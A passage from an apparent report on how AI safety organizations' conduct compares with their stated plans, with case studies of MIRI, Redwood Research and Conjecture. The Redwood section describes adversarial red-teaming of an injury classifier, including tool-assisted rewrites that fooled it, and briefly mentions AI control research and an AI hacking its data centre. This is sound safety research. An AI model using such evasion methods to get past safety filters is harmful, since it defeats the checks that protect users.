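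An organization may not reply to questions, or may reply with a press release. *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments how they had carried them out, and six responded. A refusal to answer is weak evidence, since companies ignore journalists for many reasons.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

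Suppose a checker starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the probe laboratory followed its plan. The laboratory has published papers on probes and hired probe researchers. The checker thinks the papers are four times as likely if the laboratory followed its plan as if it didn't, and the hires twice as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 1 × 4 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of about 89 percent.

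But the papers and the hiring may not be independent evidence. One large grant for probes could have paid for both. In that case, anyone who has seen the papers could already have guessed that the laboratory was hiring, so the hiring adds almost no new evidence. The odds stay at about 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

Imagine 200 laboratories, half of which followed their plans:

| What the laboratory did | Of 100 that followed the plan | Of 100 that did not |
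|---|---|---|
| Published papers on probes | 40 | 10 |
| Hired probe researchers | 80 | 40 |
| Did both, if the two are independent | 32 | 4 |
| Did both, if every laboratory that published had also hired | 40 | 10 |

In the third row, 32 of the 36 laboratories that did both (89 percent) had followed the plan. In the last row, 40 of 50 (80 percent) had.

The nine-point difference nearly doubles the chance of being wrong, from 11 to 20 percent. The error grows with the number of records. If five records each double the odds, treating them as independent gives 32 to 1, or 97 percent. If all five repeat the same announcement, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

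The table also shows that a lack of papers is only weak evidence that a laboratory didn't follow its plan. Sixty of the laboratories that followed the plan published nothing about probes, compared with 90 of those that didn't follow it. Finding no papers therefore lowers the probability that a laboratory followed the plan only from 50 to 40 percent. If it is too early for papers to have appeared, finding none shouldn't lower the probability at all.

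Nobody has the data to calculate these ratios for real alignment organizations, so the checker has to guess them. The result is no more precise than the guesses, but writing them down lets other people see where they disagree. A sceptic who starts with a one-in-five chance that the laboratory kept to its plan, accepts both ratios and treats them as independent ends up with odds of 2 to 1.

### Larks's reviews

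Larks, who has a background in institutional investment, assessed AI safety organizations somewhat as an analyst assesses companies. The reviews began with *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, which one reader called useful both to donors and to people who wanted an overview of the research. By 2021 Larks was covering a year of work by more than a dozen organizations, giving many papers their own paragraph and comparing each organization's output with its budget.

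Larks also compared reserves with planned spending to see which organizations needed money soon. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for example, had about $11 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $1.75 million in 2022, so it could last roughly six years without another donation. He relied mainly on public information, but he also emailed organizations a few questions and showed many of them drafts.

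Larks wrote these reviews to help donors choose between organizations, and they do not systematically compare each organization with its own earlier plans. They still help with that comparison, because a reader can go through six years of entries and see when an organization's work changed. Larks concentrated on papers partly because outreach is much harder to measure. He also warned in 2021 that he had conflicts of interest he could not individually disclose, so any of his assessments might be affected.

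A review of this kind depends heavily on the reviewer's taste. Alex Flint, in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, praised Larks for not merely counting papers, but doubted that anyone could quickly tell which papers had advanced the field. He thought this was extremely hard even for research from 2012. A checker can avoid some of this difficulty by asking a narrower question, such as whether a paper is about probes, which is much easier to answer than whether the paper is good.

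### The Shallow Reviews

The yearly *Shallow Reviews*, published since 2023, are organized by research agenda instead. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links from research archives, forums and other lists, used a language model to filter and sort them, then went through the results by hand. About ten people reviewed the full draft, and Arb asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at their own areas.

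The edition ends with two lists that are particularly useful for checking organizations. One covers agendas and organizations, including Safe Superintelligence, that were active but had no public technical safety output that Arb knew of that year. The other, the "graveyard", covers work that Arb knew to be inactive. For most of these entries, Arb asked people involved whether it had missed anything. The separate lists keep readers from assuming that every organization without public output has stopped working.

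Comparing editions is harder. The 2025 review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but Arb says both that the field grew and that its own search was more thorough. Arb also reorganizes its categories each year, so an agenda that seems to have vanished may only have merged with another. Arb warns that a paper's or researcher's absence from the review is not strong evidence against them.

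### Scoring companies on their commitments

Wang and colleagues came closest to a full comparison of promises with conduct. They scored all 16 companies on their 30 questions, using information the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

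The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed a year after the first group and so had much less time.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, but they would have agreed on roughly half even if each had answered yes at random about 53 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

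In this study, a company could score zero either because it did not do what it promised or because it did not publish enough evidence that it had. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so some companies with low scores may have kept their promises without disclosing it. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and could get full marks because they had nothing to label. Companies also got credit for constructive steps even if they did something contradictory elsewhere.

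Scorecards need checking too. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in one place and 100 percent in another. This doesn't change the finding that most companies had published little or nothing on the subject, but anyone quoting Palantir's score should check the underlying evidence first.

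There seems to be no 2026 rescoring of the same companies, though later reviews have covered related subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores more than 100 pages of companies' safety frameworks, and explains the scores and suggests improvements in over 100,000 words. It takes the documents at face value, and acknowledges that this could overrate a company that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. Its example is xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

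*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, has one indicator for signing safety commitments and another for disclosing how they were carried out. That separation is sensible because signing takes almost no effort.

### Ambitious and confidential work

All these reviews tend to favour organizations that produce a lot of visible work. A team that publishes six modest papers gives a reviewer more to praise than one that spends three years on a hard problem and fails. A researcher who had advised Redwood Research similarly objected that the 2023 critique of Redwood used a method that would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on. Reviews could even make the research worse if they add to the pressure to publish. In the discussion below Flint's post, one commenter blamed the pressure to publish constantly for keeping academics from deep work.

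Larks accepted that judging organizations by their record puts new ones at a disadvantage, but he thought it was still the right approach for donors with no close connection to the organization. In his view, people who know a new team well should fund it first, and outsiders can follow once it has a record.

An ambitious team can also protect itself by saying early on what outsiders should expect. If it states in its strategy that it will publish nothing for three years, then three years of silence shouldn't count for or against it, since a team that had quietly given up would also publish nothing. The team would need to offer other evidence, such as an outside reviewer's report after 18 months.

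Confidential work is harder to judge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept most of its research private by default, so Larks had little to assess. He thought donors who fund secret work on trust could be fooled by charlatans, but that refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. He didn't claim to have a solution.

Checking conduct against strategy requires less disclosure than judging the quality of research. An organization can keep its results secret and still publish each programme's staffing, cost and review date. For more sensitive questions, outsiders could rely on an auditor who sees the evidence in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of third-party assessment for the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. An audit would help only if readers had reason to trust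 the auditor and knew which promises the auditor had examined.

Companies also tend to keep more secret than they need to. Wang and colleagues concede that a company could help thieves by disclosing everything about how it protects its model weights. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of their questions on the subject, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. They also praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. The page gives outsiders a dated list of claims to test, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments. A smaller organization could produce something similar in an afternoon.

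## Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a failed programme and a move to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organizations working on AI alignment. It has changed its main approach several times, and for several years it kept most of its research secret. According to MIRI's (2024) history of its strategy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

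From 2013 MIRI's main research was agent foundations, the mathematics of how a system should reason about a world that contains it. In 2017 MIRI added a second programme, which its leaders gave up on in 2020. It now works mostly on policy and public communication.

### The 2017 research directions

MIRI started the new programme while continuing its work on agent foundations, as it told donors that year (MIRI, 2017). Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained the programme publicly in November 2018 in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that both lines of research aimed at "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example from agent foundations was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. He didn't expect engineers to use it, but a few years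 earlier nobody could have written down any such theory.

The new programme pursued the same goal by writing software. Its most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce errors. MIRI wanted a method whose workings people could understand from the start, even if it was slower or more expensive than existing ones. Soares was optimistic and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

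He did not say what evidence would end it. He came closest when he wrote that MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but he did not say what the feats were. If he had named two or three feats and a deadline, donors would have had most of an exit condition.

MIRI had made forecasts of this kind before. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) says that Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI mathematician, took over from Soares in predicting each year's progress in different research areas. MIRI also aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and by late 2018 it reported a net gain of two. The hiring goal was only a milestone, and it measured the team's size rather than its progress.

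### Reasons for secrecy

In the same post, Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Several of his reasons were about speed. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he thought outsiders would get little out of them. He and his colleagues had also noticed that they avoided certain ideas when they expected to publish, because they would first have to work out whether the ideas were dangerous. Researchers reported that they thought more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

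The safety reason was that a good theory of how to aim a powerful AI system might also help people build one. Soares thought MIRI should publish its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds and makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster. But probability theory, which looks equally harmless, was central to the invention of modern machine learning. Soares thought it would be very hard to know in advance which of the two a discovery resembled, and MIRI could always publish later.

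He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to get useful criticism from other scientists, and to raise money, since donors couldn't see whether the work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to bear most of these disadvantages in full. They had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it was less short of money.

### What an outsider could have known before 2020

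Four days after Soares's post, MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but falling short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018).

Those donors could find some traces of the hidden programme. MIRI announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in Haskell, the language Soares said the team used for much of its code. Tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list Kmett as MIRI's best-paid employee in every year from 2018 to 2021. Total spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020. But the returns came late, and MIRI filed the one for 2018 on 13 November 2019, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* on Siviq, a site that compares nonprofits' filings.

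This evidence suggests that MIRI was following its stated plan. It had promised a larger, more software-heavy research effort, and it hired programmers and spent more. But it would have done the same whether the research was going well or badly, so a donor couldn't tell from these records whether the programme was working.

In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), Larks could explain what the agent-foundations researchers were trying to do, but outsiders knew little about the 2017 programme beyond Soares's general description.

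Donors did get one warning in December 2019, when MIRI wrote that it was making "steady progress" on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results so far. An attentive donor could have become worried then, a year before the programme ended, but could not have found out how bad the results were. MIRI spent $17.4 million on all its activities from 2018 to 2020, and it later described the 2017 programme as its largest focus of those years.

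### The December 2020 update

MIRI (2020) announced in December that the programme had made little progress and that its leaders were looking for something better. Soares wrote that the part that had most excited him, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". By this he meant only that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope" in the project to keep putting their main efforts into it.

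He didn't know why it had failed. The team might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory behind it might have been wrong. Regardless of any particular result, he also argued, alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so they should drop a project that moves too slowly for one that might finish in time, even if the slow one would eventually succeed.

MIRI did not shut the programme down completely. Some of its staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others stayed to try to rescue it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

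Agent foundations continued, and MIRI's favourite public work of 2020 came from outside the failed programme. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy was working with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, and most of its other research was still secret too.

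The update also listed three possible next steps for MIRI, all of them research plans: taking in a variety of approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying ideas from the 2017 programme forward in another form.

### From regrouping to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new plan. Meanwhile, it supported both older programmes on a smaller scale and wrote up its reasons for pessimism. It kept the agent-foundations team the same size. The tax return for 2022, reproduced in Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, reports that the research team "continued to make progress" while its leaders searched for promising directions. It also records a new machine-learning team that worked on an agenda Soares sponsored.

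MIRI set no deadline for this search, and its finances didn't impose one. The table combines ProPublica's figures for 2017 to 2024 with the audited accounts for 2025, all in millions of dollars.

| Year | Spending | Donations and grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 6.8 | 25.8 | 29.6 |
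| 2022 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 12.4 |

In the year after it admitted failure, MIRI received more than in the previous four years combined. Cryptocurrency is a likelier explanation than donors rewarding honesty. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists among its largest donors an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021, and MIRI has said that such donors give more in boom years. At the end of 2021, it had enough money for more than four years at that year's rate of spending. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, so for six years it did not have to present its plans to donors through one.

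MIRI adopted the new plan in 2023 and explained it in its 2024 strategy update. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and communications would support that goal. MIRI would also continue a portfolio of research that included technical alignment.

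Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that MIRI had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The second was that the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and at a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking for everyone's probability of doom. Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan he knew of.

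The move to policy reversed Soares's written position in 2018 that MIRI's strength was research and that enough other people were doing outreach. It was also not among the three options of December 2020. A donor who gave in 2021 because of those options would have been funding a search whose outcome MIRI did not foresee.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented from the change in the update itself. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One commenter objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. That objection is fair, and it also applies to MIRI's own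 failure. If Soares couldn't tell whether the theory or the execution was at fault, the 2017 programme showed little about anyone else's chances.

### Conduct since 2024

MIRI's output, staff and spending all moved from alignment research towards policy and communications, though at different speeds. Outsiders should have seen these changes if MIRI meant what it said in 2024.

The work MIRI highlights has shifted from mathematical theory in 2020 to governance and public communication. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, lists three papers under research, all about governance. One covers what tests of AI models can and cannot do to prevent catastrophes, another how countries could verify an international agreement on AI, and the third how regulators should treat the assumptions behind such tests. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone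 Dies*, a book for general readers that became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI also drafted an international agreement to go with its argument. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international coordination. These examples are MIRI's own selections, not a full count of its work.

The governance papers came from a new technical governance team, which studies questions such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs. This is fairly close to the research Thiergart had asked for. By December 2025, MIRI also had a communications team of about seven full-time people, including Soares and Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2025). One reader of MIRI (2024) had wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could make such a pivot. MIRI managed it partly with new teams and partly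 by moving its two best-known researchers into communications.

The record on alignment research is less consistent. Bourgon had written that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI (2024) ranked technical alignment below policy, communications and governance research. The agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left in mid-2024 to work independently. In December, a member of the communications staff said on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI was doing "much less" alignment research than before. A year later, MIRI described its remaining alignment research as a small amount. Bourgon had counted research in support of policy as part of the portfolio, so MIRI could say that the research team did expand. But anyone who expected its alignment programmes to continue on a similar scale would have been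 wrong within a year.

MIRI's tax return for 2024 would have been a poor way to detect that departure. It still lists Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another agent-foundations researcher, among the best-paid employees, because it reports earnings during the year rather than who remained at the end. It gives a total of 28 employees, compared with 32 for 2022, but doesn't show which teams they worked in.

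Spending was the last thing to change. In 2024 MIRI spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach, so a donor who looked only at the totals could have concluded that the pivot hadn't happened. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $1.8 million for research and $3.8 million for outreach. Advertising alone rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025, the year of the book. The auditors signed these accounts in July 2026, four months before the extended deadline for the tax return.

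Even the $1.8 million overstates the alignment work, because MIRI classifies most of its governance work as research. The opening note of the accounts still describes MIRI's activity as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", so someone who read only that description would think MIRI's work hadn't changed since it began agent foundations.

MIRI resumed public fundraising in December 2025, asking for $6 million and warning that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of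 Facebook, gave $10 million. With those two gifts, MIRI again had enough money for several years.

### Donors and secret research

This example supports the case against funding secret research on trust. The 345 people who gave in late 2018 had to rely on Soares's judgement that the work was promising, and two years later he no longer thought it was. They had no way to check his optimism at the time or his explanation afterwards. The 2020 update contains no technical account of what the team had tried, so other researchers learned that MIRI had failed without learning what to avoid, and nobody outside could help Soares work out whether the theory or the execution was to blame.

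Soares's safety argument is a serious reply. If the programme had succeeded, it might have produced ideas that speed up dangerous AI, and nobody could have known in 2018 that it would fail. Publication is also irreversible. Larks worried that donors who fund only visible work would encourage researchers to publish.

But this argument covers only the technical ideas, not staffing, costs or review dates. In 2025 a commenter on the fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) asked for this sort of information about any projects MIRI considered too dangerous to describe, including how many hours had gone into them and whether they were still running. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI didn't publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget.

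A private auditor could have checked the research itself. In 2018 MIRI could have given the auditor its list of "short-term feats" and a date in 2020 for checking them, and the auditor would have reported only how many the team had achieved. Donors would have learned more from that number than from the word "disappointed".

### An exit rule or candour afterwards

The 2020 decision was an unannounced-condition pivot. It came about because Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope, which outsiders could not observe, and MIRI had published no threshold or date for such a decision. The two had also devised much of the programme they were judging.

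MIRI's decision to stop the programme seems to have been a judgement that Soares and Yudkowsky reached gradually. In his 2020 explanation, Soares cited slow progress and lost hope, and didn't mention any result that the team had expected by then and failed to get. MIRI may still have had a private exit rule. Soares said in 2018 that he and his colleagues knew what early progress should look like, and they may have stopped when their results didn't match it. The disappointment they reported in December 2019 would fit this.

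They still deserve credit for it. Research on escalation suggests that people favour projects they chose themselves, yet these two gave up on theirs after about three years. Because the work was secret, MIRI could also have easily let the programme fade away without telling anyone. Instead, it said publicly that the programme had "failed" when no outsider was in a position to say so first. That is good evidence of its leaders' honesty, but it wouldn't have helped a donor in 2019 predict when they would stop.

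MIRI's present strategy has the same gap. The 2024 update explains the purpose of the policy work but not what would make MIRI abandon it, and in December 2025 MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. In the comments on the update, someone defending MIRI's position wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. MIRI could turn that into an exit condition by saying what kind of alignment result would make it doubt the premise, and who would judge whether a result qualified.

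## Redwood Research and Conjecture: early projects dropped

MIRI's donors could not see its research programme failing because the work was secret. Redwood Research and Conjecture did much of their early work in public, so outsiders can see more of what went wrong. Redwood, a nonprofit that started in 2021, described its first large project before it had the main results, and later said that the project had fallen well short. Conjecture, a London company, changed its research agenda less than a year after its public launch in April 2022, and doesn't seem to have said beforehand what would lead it to change course.

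### The injury classifier

An AI system could behave well in almost every situation and still do something catastrophic in one that its developers never tested. Redwood wanted to practise preventing such rare disasters on a harmless version of the problem, so it tried to make a language model write story continuations in which no character was ever injured.

A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and produced a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

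The classifier learned from fan fiction examples that people had labelled by hand, and some were hard to label. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count as injury, so the labellers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes a project involving a dozen researchers and 4,300 stories about Alex Rider. The team had picked its stories in alphabetical order, so almost all of them were about him.

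*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used adversarial training to make the classifier more reliable, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these to produce many more. The contractors then got a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three methods supplied about 19,000 labelled training examples.

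### A public standard without a deadline

Redwood published its standard for success well before these results. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) wrote that the first goal was a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. The filter also had to preserve quality, meaning that people comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences should prefer the filtered one about half the time. The team planned to wait until it knew of no more unsafe outputs, then offer a bounty to anyone who could produce one.

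The bounty would have been a good test because outsiders would have run it, but the standard was vague about how rare failures had to be. Shlegeris didn't know how many nines of reliability to aim for (99.99 percent is four nines), and suggested enough that the team would have to invent something new. He also excluded injuries that the story-writing model had not understood, but said he wasn't sure how to define those.

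Shlegeris gave no deadline and did not say what Redwood would do if the classifier failed, so the project had a public standard for success but no exit condition.

### What adversarial training changed

The table gives the results that Ziegler and colleagues reported for the classifier before adversarial training and after all three rounds.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in an ordinary test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
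| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered sentences (50% means no loss of quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The filter preserved quality even though it rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.18 percent chance of containing an injury. Most stories can continue in many harmless ways, so discarding a quarter of the harmless sentences did little damage.

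Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Two misses are too few to show much, since halving the true failure rate would have reduced the expected number only from two to one. Even with no misses, the test would have shown only that the filter probably missed fewer than one injury in about 800, which falls short of 99.9% reliability. Redwood would have needed a far larger test to demonstrate the reliability it wanted.

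The clearest improvement was that contractors needed about twice as long to fool the classifier. But with the tool they could still fool it in under half an hour, and Shlegeris had hoped nobody would be able to at all.

### Redwood's own verdict

Redwood announced these results in May 2022. That September, its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged that the announcement had been too positive and that the project had produced much less progress on alignment than the team had hoped. The team still found failures when it sampled sentences at random, and some failures were blatant. With about 40 minutes' work, a team member got a sentence past the filter in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury.

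The team thought it had trained the classifier on the wrong failures. It had told contractors to get the lowest classifier score they could while keeping the injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone's throat had been cut the day before. Training on these did little to help the classifier recognize more obvious injuries, such as exploding eyes.

The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of these attacks. If so, the longer attack times in the table overstate how much safer the classifier had become. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. When the team relaxed the filter to reject only sentences that the classifier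 rated more likely than not to contain an injury, the filter accepted more than 99 percent of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for checking, most of which contained an injury.

Redwood also found the task flawed because the classifier could fail simply by not understanding a sentence. Using a larger model might have fixed that without teaching anyone much about alignment. The disasters that worry Redwood most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in, require skill, so the team decided that future tasks should involve failures that only a capable model could cause.

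Because of these mistakes, Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work. Soares had been similarly unsure why MIRI's programme failed, but Redwood published its data, its methods and a list of its errors, so other researchers could form their own view.

### What Redwood did next

The team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches, and moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised on this work, later wrote that Redwood stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted. He thought Redwood should have been able to decide this after one or two months. Some of the delay came from not knowing the existing research, and the team once spent a few weeks stuck on a version of a standard problem.

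When the team chose the simpler tasks in September 2022, it listed the questions it hoped to answer, including whether a model trained against weak attacks would resist stronger ones. A time box, with a set date for reviewing the answers, would have helped.

Redwood also worked on interpretability, and brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers for a short programme on it. By March 2023 it was reportedly moving away from interpretability too. Since then it has mainly researched AI control, or how to get useful work out of AI models safely even if they can't be trusted.

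### The critique of Redwood

In 2023, anonymous writers began publishing a series of critiques of well-known AI safety laboratories on the Effective Altruism Forum. They started with Redwood on 31 March, after showing the organization a draft.

The critics compared Redwood's output with its funding. Redwood had received about $21 million in grants, $20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. Its website listed six research projects, and conferences had accepted two of its papers. The critics also talked to current and former staff. Some of their reviewers had seen unpublished research and thought it was generally worse than the published work.

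They concluded that Redwood had done some useful research but far too little for the money. They blamed a shortage of experienced machine-learning researchers for at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which led to several people losing their jobs. They also criticized Redwood's working conditions, relying mostly on confidential conversations that readers couldn't check. But they praised Redwood's willingness to drop an agenda that wasn't working, because they had seen other organizations keep pursuing poor ones.

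The critics' funding comparison is less damaging than it looks. They put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and doubted that its output was 3.5 times better. That ratio seems to include the third of Redwood's $21 million that paid for Constellation, an office it ran for several organizations. The other $14 million over two years is about $7 million a year, a little over twice the center's $3 million. The critics themselves noted that the two organizations had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

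The critics called the failure of the injury classifier "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers against adversarial attacks, and on one well-known test the best-defended classifiers still labelled fewer than half the images correctly after barely visible changes. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought a proper review of earlier research could have saved Redwood considerable time and money.

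Steinhardt was the adviser who objected that such a method makes any ambitious programme look bad. He argued that almost any failure can seem obvious afterwards, and that people had expected many of his most successful projects to fail and advised him against them. He agreed that a typical machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's goal infeasible, but did not consider that a reason to avoid it. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but worked on it badly.

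The critics replied that they had not meant to attack Redwood's choice of problem, and were mainly concerned that Redwood had brought no new idea to it. They and Steinhardt therefore disagreed less than the original exchange suggests, since Steinhardt also thought Redwood should have known the earlier research better.

His objection is a good answer to the claim that the failure was predictable, because the critics made that claim only after Redwood had admitted failing. But Redwood had concluded six months earlier, using its own standard, that the project had failed, so that conclusion didn't depend on the critics' method of judging output.

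### Conjecture's first agenda

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021 and raised about $10 million in 2022, mainly from commercial investors. It first worked on interpretability and on more theoretical questions about alignment. One of its projects studied how a neural network divides its possible inputs into regions and treats each region differently. Another used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate a larger network's activity into features that people can understand.

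According to a researcher who later defended Conjecture, the company was unhappy with the speed and quality of its research after the first of these projects, so it started a new project every two weeks or so, wrote up preliminary results and moved on if they weren't promising enough. These sprints were close to time boxes, but Conjecture alone decided what was "promising enough", and a two-week limit on each project did not determine when the whole agenda should end.

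### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* introduced the new agenda on 25 February 2023 as the company's primary safety proposal. Conjecture would build systems whose limits people could predict, instead of trying to align an artificial general intelligence directly.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, from October 2023, describes assembling an AI system from components, with language models trained for specific tasks and used sparingly. The system as a whole should reason in steps that a person can follow. For example, a company might automate an office procedure with separate components that read a form, check it against a rule and draft a reply, so that someone could inspect the work at each stage.

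Conjecture said it chose the new goal because bounded systems would be far simpler to build than aligned ones and still a useful step towards alignment. That is a reason to start on cognitive emulation, but it isn't a result that counted against interpretability. The company had also published a retrospective admitting mistakes, and later agreed that its early research output had been weak.

The company's plan for 2025 and beyond, published almost two years later, gives a clearer reason. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) write that "reverse engineering seems hopeless" as a way to learn everything an already trained model contains. If they already believed this in early 2023, it would explain why they gave up interpretability as a main agenda. They could have turned it into an exit condition by stating how much of a trained model their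 tools had to explain, and by when. They did not abandon the techniques entirely, since the roadmap also mentions in-house tools that examine a network's internal activity to find faults in prompts.

Staff departures confirm that Conjecture dropped interpretability. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse autoencoders. Conjecture had apparently published no condition for dropping interpretability, so this was an unannounced-condition pivot.

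### The 2024 roadmap and what followed

The roadmap divides the route to cognitive emulation into five phases, some of which overlap.

| Phase | Plan | Status in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactics, a platform for building and running AI programs | Open for outsiders to try |
| 2 | CTAC, a programming language with language models built in | Early proof of concept |
| 3 | Combining many small AI programs without losing oversight | Some debugging tools in use internally |
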